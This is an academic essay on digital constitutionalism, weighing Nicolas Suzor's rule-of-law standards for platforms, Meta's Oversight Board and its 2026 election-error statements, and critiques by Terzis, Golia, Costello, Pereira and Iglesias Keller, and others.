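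Users can go to the Oversight Board only after they have used up Meta's own appeals, and the Board then chooses which cases to hear. According to its *HOW WE ARE GOVERNED*, it gives priority to cases that could affect many users, matter greatly to public debate or raise important questions about Meta's policies. That makes sense for a body that wants to influence the rules, but it leaves most people who lose a post without a hearing. European users can also take ordinary complaints to the dispute bodies under the Digital Services Act, but those bodies cannot bind Meta as the Board can.

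Suzor was among the Oversight Board's first members in May 2020, when Reuters profiled them, and the Board's *Get to Know Our Board Members* still listed him in April 2026. Members can serve up to three three-year terms, according to Carozza and San Martín's *Oversight Board Leadership Update*, so someone who joined in 2020 could stay until 2029. Members contract with the Board, not with Meta. Meta cannot remove them and has had no part in choosing new ones since April 2023. These protections go well beyond those of an internal complaints team, but Suzor's membership still gives him a stake in the Board's reputation, which is relevant when he discusses it. He set out his standards for judging platforms before the Board existed.

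The three theories lead to different views of Meta's Oversight Board. By Suzor's standards, the Board provides independent review that Meta's contracts lacked, though only in the cases it hears. Celeste counts private adjudicators' decisions among the responses that make up constitutionalisation. De Gregorio is warier, and describes the Board partly as an attempt to legitimise private governance by creating an alternative to public enforcement. His suspicion has some basis, because the Board's authority comes from documents that Meta agreed to, not from statute.

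The Board has been willing to criticise Meta. MediaPost's *Meta Oversight Board Challenges Account-Banning Process* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Board said a ban raised "serious questions" about due process in how Meta deactivates accounts. Suzor had found the same problem in Facebook's termination clauses a decade earlier.

On 20 October 2026 the Oversight Board (2026) published a statement by its co-chairs about Meta's errors during election campaigns. Meta had removed the Instagram account of No Kings, a protest movement against President Trump, ahead of the American midterm elections. It had also applied its fraud rules too broadly and restricted advertising accounts belonging to Brazil's president, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva, who was running for re-election. The co-chairs said that Meta's systems for preventing mistakes should have caught the No Kings error, and that expert reviewers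 should have seen the Brazilian case. They could not tell why No Kings had been left out of cross-check, a programme that gives designated accounts a human review before Meta acts against them.

Combs (2026), in *Oversight board blasts Meta for removing content linked to 'No Kings' movement*, reported that Meta blamed technical glitches, while critics complained of suppression. The published facts do not settle the matter. After Brazil's 2022 election, the Oversight Board had asked Meta for a measurable way to evaluate its election work. In an October 2026 statement, the Board's co-chairs complained that Meta still published totals, such as the number of accounts removed, without showing how often its enforcement went wrong. Error rates by country or political side would let outsiders at least begin to distinguish accidental errors from bias, but the co-chairs' statement does not oblige Meta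 to publish them.

Cross-check is hard to reconcile with Suzor's demand for equal treatment, because an important civic group gets a human reviewer before it loses its account and an ordinary user may not. There is a good argument for this during an election, when a wrongful removal can do harm that a later apology won't repair, but Meta would need to publish clear criteria for who qualifies.

In March 2026, Meta announced a plan to moderate with large language models, which could change how well it meets the standards on reasons and consistency. In *Respecting Human Rights When Using LLMs in Content Moderation* (Oversight Board, 2026), the Board welcomed the prospect of better explanations for users but warned about bias and invented output. A model might write a clear, courteous explanation that has little to do with why Meta removed the post, and a user who relied on it would appeal on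 the wrong grounds. The Board has asked for evidence on how to send difficult cases to human reviewers and how appeals should work under the new system.

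## Criticisms and replies

Several critics of digital constitutionalism fear that platforms can adopt the vocabulary and habits of constitutional government without giving up any power. A platform might, for example, give a courteous explanation that hides the real reason for a decision.

### Constitutional language and private power

Marta Maroni raised this objection against Suzor in a 2020 review of *Lawless*. *Against digital constitutionalism* (Terzis, 2024) quotes Maroni's warning against "normalising the language of constitutionalism" in a setting that lacks constitutionalism's usual standards. Maroni also borrows the term "managerialism" from the international lawyer Martti Koskenniemi, who uses it for the habit of treating rules as if their meaning were fixed. If the word is aimed at Suzor, it fits the 2016 draft badly, because Suzor accepts there that rules are always imprecise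 and calls the task of limiting platforms "inherently political".

Jane Pereira and Clara Iglesias Keller (2022), in *Digital Constitutionalism: Contradictions of a Loose Concept*, explain why the word "constitutionalism" matters. Constitutionalism arose in the liberal revolutions of the eighteenth century as a doctrine for limiting the state and protecting individuals. In the twentieth century, authoritarian governments adopted written constitutions that did not limit power, which the political scientist Giovanni Sartori called facade constitutions. The label still helped those governments. Pereira and Iglesias Keller point out that when people hear of a constitutional monarchy, they assume that something restrains the monarch.

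Platforms could benefit from constitutional language in the same way. Celeste quotes the two authors' warning that it could "disguise" private power or even "reinforce" it, resulting in what they call "constitutions without constitutionalism". Facebook gave some grounds for this worry in 2009, when it renamed its terms of service a "Statement of Rights and Responsibilities".

Pereira and Iglesias Keller criticise the whole school, with Suzor as one example among many. They also complain that the term covers too much, from campaigners' declarations to EU legislation. They accept it when it means adding new rights to a state's constitution, such as a right to data protection in Brazil, because traditional constitutionalism has often taken on new topics. Celeste answers that nobody has ever agreed on one definition of "constitution" either, and that the variety of meanings reflects a complicated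 subject. This defends the research better than it defends the word, and Celeste partly concedes the point by asking authors to say which approach they are taking. Suzor largely avoids this criticism because he lists the values he means.

Costello (2023), in *Faux ami?*, argues that most of what is called digital constitutionalism is "private policy". Companies profess constitutional values, but their rules still rest on contract. Users get less protection than a constitution would give them, while the companies gain the legitimacy that people associate with constitutions. Costello's main example is Meta's Oversight Board. According to Celeste, Costello would abandon the expression "digital constitutionalism".

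Costello discusses Suzor by name and likens him to Berman. Costello notes that Berman argued only that constitutional values should apply to the governance of digital spaces, and did not describe that governance as already constitutional. On Costello's own reading, then, Suzor is demanding that platforms follow constitutional values, without claiming that they already do.

Celeste's general reply is that scholars use constitutionalism as a "lens" or "litmus test" to assess how much progress a platform has made toward constitutional standards. They take the constitutions of states as a model but do not expect companies to copy them in full. Celeste admits that companies' own use of constitutional language is partly marketing, and asks critics not to confuse it with the scholars' use. Celeste also correctly notes that traditionalists made the same objections to earlier theories of constitutionalism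 beyond the state, but this does not show that the objections are wrong.

A test of platforms is useful only if they can fail it, and they can clearly fail Suzor's. In a passage of the 2018 article that Pereira and Iglesias Keller quote, he writes that platforms "currently perform very poorly" against minimum standards, a finding no company could use to advertise itself. It is harder to be sure that Celeste's theory can give a bad result, because a company's own rules can count towards constitutionalisation even if the company wrote them to suit itself.

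The objection still partly applies to Suzor. In the draft, he calls terms of service "constitutional documents" because they help constitute and govern a shared space, though he adds that they rarely limit the powers they grant. Pereira and Iglesias Keller distrust this neutral, descriptive use of "constitutional", and Suzor could have made his argument without it.

Companies can also use Suzor's standards to claim legitimacy while keeping sole control of their rules. A platform that publishes reports, gives reasons and hears appeals will do better on several of the standards, and can then cite the improvement as proof that it is legitimate. Celeste's distinction between scholarly and commercial uses of "digital constitutionalism" won't prevent this. Celeste cites Facebook's report on its consultation about the Oversight Board as an example of a company using the concept.

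### Fair procedure and democratic authority

However fair the procedure, someone has to decide what the rules say. Haggart and Iglesias Keller think Suzor pays too little attention to who that should be. In a conference version of *Democratic legitimacy in global platform governance*, which they published as an article in 2021, they adapt a framework that political scientists developed for the European Union. It divides legitimacy into three parts:

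- Input legitimacy depends on whether the people affected can take part in making the rules, and can change them.
- Throughput legitimacy depends on the quality of the process, including whether it is effective, open and accountable.
- Output legitimacy depends on whether the results improve people's lives and fit their values.

People expect a good process, so having one adds little legitimacy, although a bad process can discredit a good policy. A good process also can't make up for rules that people had no say in. Most of Suzor's standards concern process, or "throughput", so on this view a platform could satisfy them and still lack legitimacy.

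Haggart and Iglesias Keller use Facebook's Oversight Board as an example. Before creating it, Facebook held workshops that 650 people from 88 countries attended, and 1,206 people answered an online questionnaire. At most 1,856 people therefore took part, fewer than one in a million of Facebook's roughly 2.5 billion users at the time. About 360 times as many had taken part in Facebook's last user vote. The Board improved the procedure for a few disputes, but Facebook continued to write the rules.

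Haggart and Iglesias Keller criticise Suzor mainly for the 2018 article he wrote with Van Geelen and West. They say it gives "short shrift" to the question of who may set rules. They also say it does not address conflicts between rights, such as freedom of expression and freedom from discrimination. In their view, it takes private control of platforms for granted and leaves the state no role as regulator, even in theory.

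The complaint about conflicting rights is unfair to Suzor's work as a whole, because these conflicts are one of his main reasons for starting with procedure. In the draft, Suzor describes procedural safeguards as "the lowest common denominator" of almost all theories of the rule of law and quotes the legal scholars Trebilcock and Daniels, who consider them necessary but not sufficient.

Procedure alone will not settle conflicts over what platforms should allow. Suppose one platform bans insults to religion and another allows them, and both publish clear rules, give reasons and hear appeals. Both do equally well on procedure, and a user who thinks their platform chose the wrong rule gets clear reasons but no change to the rule. Suzor reasonably leaves the choice of rule to politics, but he does not say whose political process should decide.

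In the draft, though, Suzor writes that states have a continuing duty to ensure that domestic laws, including contract law, make businesses respect human rights. He also warns against relying on property, contract and the "invisible hand of the market" to produce good governance. These passages are about limiting platforms' rules, and he says much less about who should write those rules. His standard of consent requires genuine consultation, which is much weaker than a power to change the rules.

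Haggart and Iglesias Keller are right about input legitimacy. It matters little for a hobby forum but a great deal for a network with billions of members. It is also hard to achieve, as Facebook's votes showed. National parliaments have a better claim to represent the public than a website poll does, but each represents only one country, and the large platforms operate in nearly every country.

Rachel Griffin takes the argument further in a 2023 article about rule-of-law approaches to social media in general. In Terzis's summary, these approaches risk legitimising unequal power and protecting companies from democratic control unless they also challenge the structure of the digital economy. Griffin doesn't reject the idea altogether, since Celeste cites a 2022 essay by Griffin that proposes a left-wing version of digital constitutionalism. Suzor's standards do leave the ownership of platforms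 unchanged. He could fairly answer that someone who has wrongly lost an account needs reasons and an appeal now, whether or not the economy changes later. That is a good argument for fair procedure, but it doesn't show that such procedure is enough.

Appeals can also reach only a few of a platform's errors. Haggart and Iglesias Keller quote the legal scholar Evelyn Douek, who wrote in 2019 that the Oversight Board could correct errors in only "the smallest fraction" of Facebook's decisions. Court rulings can also affect people outside the case. In Brazil, a television personality and her boyfriend sued YouTube to protect their privacy over a video of them, and copies kept reappearing after the court ordered its removal. The judge then told internet providers to block YouTube across the country, which cut off millions of users for 48 hours.

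Douek's point is about the Board, but it applies to any scheme that depends mainly on individual appeals. Suzor's scheme does not, because in the draft he also asks for transparency "at an aggregate level" and expects that independent audits and experiments will be needed to find "systemic errors and inequalities". The Instagram study he later worked on was an attempt at this. An audit can reveal that a platform has wrongly removed one kind of photograph thousands of times, whereas a successful appeal restores one photograph to the user who complained.

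### Where platforms get their power

According to Terzis, digital constitutionalists assume that technology companies grew powerful because law was absent, and then prescribe more law. Terzis mainly criticises Celeste, De Gregorio and the Italian legal scholar Golia, and briefly mentions Suzor as someone who applies the rule of law to platforms. Terzis argues that law helped to build the companies' power. For example, the European Commission allowed Google to buy the advertising company DoubleClick, and the General Data Protection Regulation recognised direct marketing as a legitimate reason for using personal data. When the law did restrict large companies, they could sometimes afford not to comply.

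Terzis also thinks the school exaggerates how new the problem is. Lawyers have argued for decades about how to hold transnational corporations responsible for human rights abuses, without much success. Terzis suggests that digital companies seem exceptional partly because they affect people in the Global North, whereas manufacturers mainly affect people in former colonies.

Suzor had made part of this argument in the 2016 draft, where he pointed out that the state backs platforms' property and contracts. The draft also connects platforms' claims to absolute control with the eighteenth-century jurist William Blackstone's description of property as "sole and despotic dominion", and adds that owners can exclude people from a server more completely than they ever could from land. So the charge of overlooking law's role does not apply to Suzor, who thinks the law gave platforms their power and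 then did little to limit it.

Suzor treats the state's involvement as a reason to limit how platforms use their power, but Terzis asks whether companies should have that power at all. Terzis observes that the public gets to debate which content moderation strategy is best, but not whether it wants social media funded by advertising. A platform could meet all of Suzor's procedural standards and still make its money by tracking people. Suzor's human rights standard might cover tracking, through the right to privacy, but he develops that standard least.

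Terzis says that anyone serious about constitutionalising these companies would need to take part in designing their products, and admits that the companies won't allow it. This makes the criticism more radical than Suzor's proposal but harder to act on. Regulators can already enforce platforms' duties to give reasons and hear appeals, as the EU has begun to do, without first redesigning the industry.

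Terzis's other main objection is that the school treats users as if they were citizens. Citizens can collectively renegotiate how they are governed, whereas users can only accept or refuse a platform's terms. They "cannot push back", and the platform treats them as a source of data and labour. Terzis argues that the companies' business model depends on one-sided contracts, and so doesn't regard them as a flaw that better legislation could fix.

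Suzor distrusts these contracts too, and writes in the draft that terms nobody bargains over are unlikely to ever reflect an optimal bargain. But Suzor describes users as continually trying to renegotiate a "social contract" with platforms, an idea Terzis considers futile in the digital world.

The evidence partly supports each of them. Facebook gave way to protests over its terms in 2009, and Suzor reports that groups such as Women, Action and the Media have sometimes pressed platforms into changing theirs. So users can push back, at least when they organise. But they have won changes to particular rules, and Facebook still depends on advertising.

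### Golia and societal constitutionalism

In *Critique of digital constitutionalism*, Golia (2023) wants to rebuild the theory, whereas Terzis would rather move beyond it. Golia criticizes the school as a whole for assuming that Western liberal constitutionalism is a good model. That tradition sharply separates the state from society, treats people as free and rational individuals, and relies heavily on courts to protect their rights.

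Golia uses Lloyd v Google, which the UK Supreme Court decided in November 2021, to illustrate the problem. Richard Lloyd, a consumer campaigner, sued on behalf of more than four million people whose data Google had allegedly used for commercial purposes without their knowledge or consent. The court ruled unanimously for Google, holding that the law then in force did not compensate people merely for losing control of their data. Each person would have to show how Google had misused their data and what damage this had caused. A small wrong to each of four million people can be a large wrong overall, but a system built on individual claims has trouble accounting for the total harm.

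Golia's alternative is societal constitutionalism, a theory associated with the sociologist David Sciulli and the legal theorist Gunther Teubner. Its premise is that modern society consists of partly independent systems, such as politics, the economy, science and the press. Each system has its own driving force, such as power in politics, money in the economy and news in the press, and each can harm people or the other systems by expanding. In this theory, a constitution is any set of norms, whether or not it comes from a state, that both enables such a system to work and limits its expansion.

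The theory covers harm that nobody intends. Golia gives the example of scientific research, where pressure to publish encourages people to manipulate data even if no official abuses their authority. Similarly, if a platform's software promotes whatever holds people's attention, careful reporting may lose its audience even though no moderator has broken a rule and no user has a decision to appeal.

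Golia argues that a system will limit itself only if outsiders put enough pressure on it and its internal structures are open to their demands. States remain central to both conditions, so societal constitutionalism is not simply a case for letting companies regulate themselves. According to Terzis, Golia's proposals include taxes on data collection and forms of corporate governance that give people a collective say in decisions.

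The objection applies only partly to Suzor. He already treats companies as regulators, and in the draft he calls faith in the neutrality of property and contract a "liberal fallacy". But his core principle comes from Dicey, and his standards of consent and due process mainly protect an individual user against a rule or a decision. They work much better for a deleted photograph than for a slow change in what millions of people read. The audits he calls for would help detect such a change, but the five standards give little guidance on what a platform should then do.

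Golia called the neutral notion of ideology in Celeste's theory "sanitised". Celeste replies that digital constitutionalism has a clear ideological position because it stands for definite values. Golia also cautioned against imagining a perfect constitutional balance before the internet. Celeste answers that the earlier balance meant that society had norms addressing its problems, not that it had solved them. Celeste does accept that supporters of digital constitutionalism should explain more clearly how their arguments relate to older constitutional theories.

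The critics also disagree with one another. Terzis thinks societal constitutionalism would be useful only if the people affected had a real say in how companies design products, and that it otherwise risks becoming a theory of everything. Pereira and Iglesias Keller count it among the theories that stretched the word "constitution". They want to keep constitutionalism close to the state, while Golia wants to free it. Suzor applies standards from the state's tradition to platforms, so he could not satisfy one side without moving further from the other.
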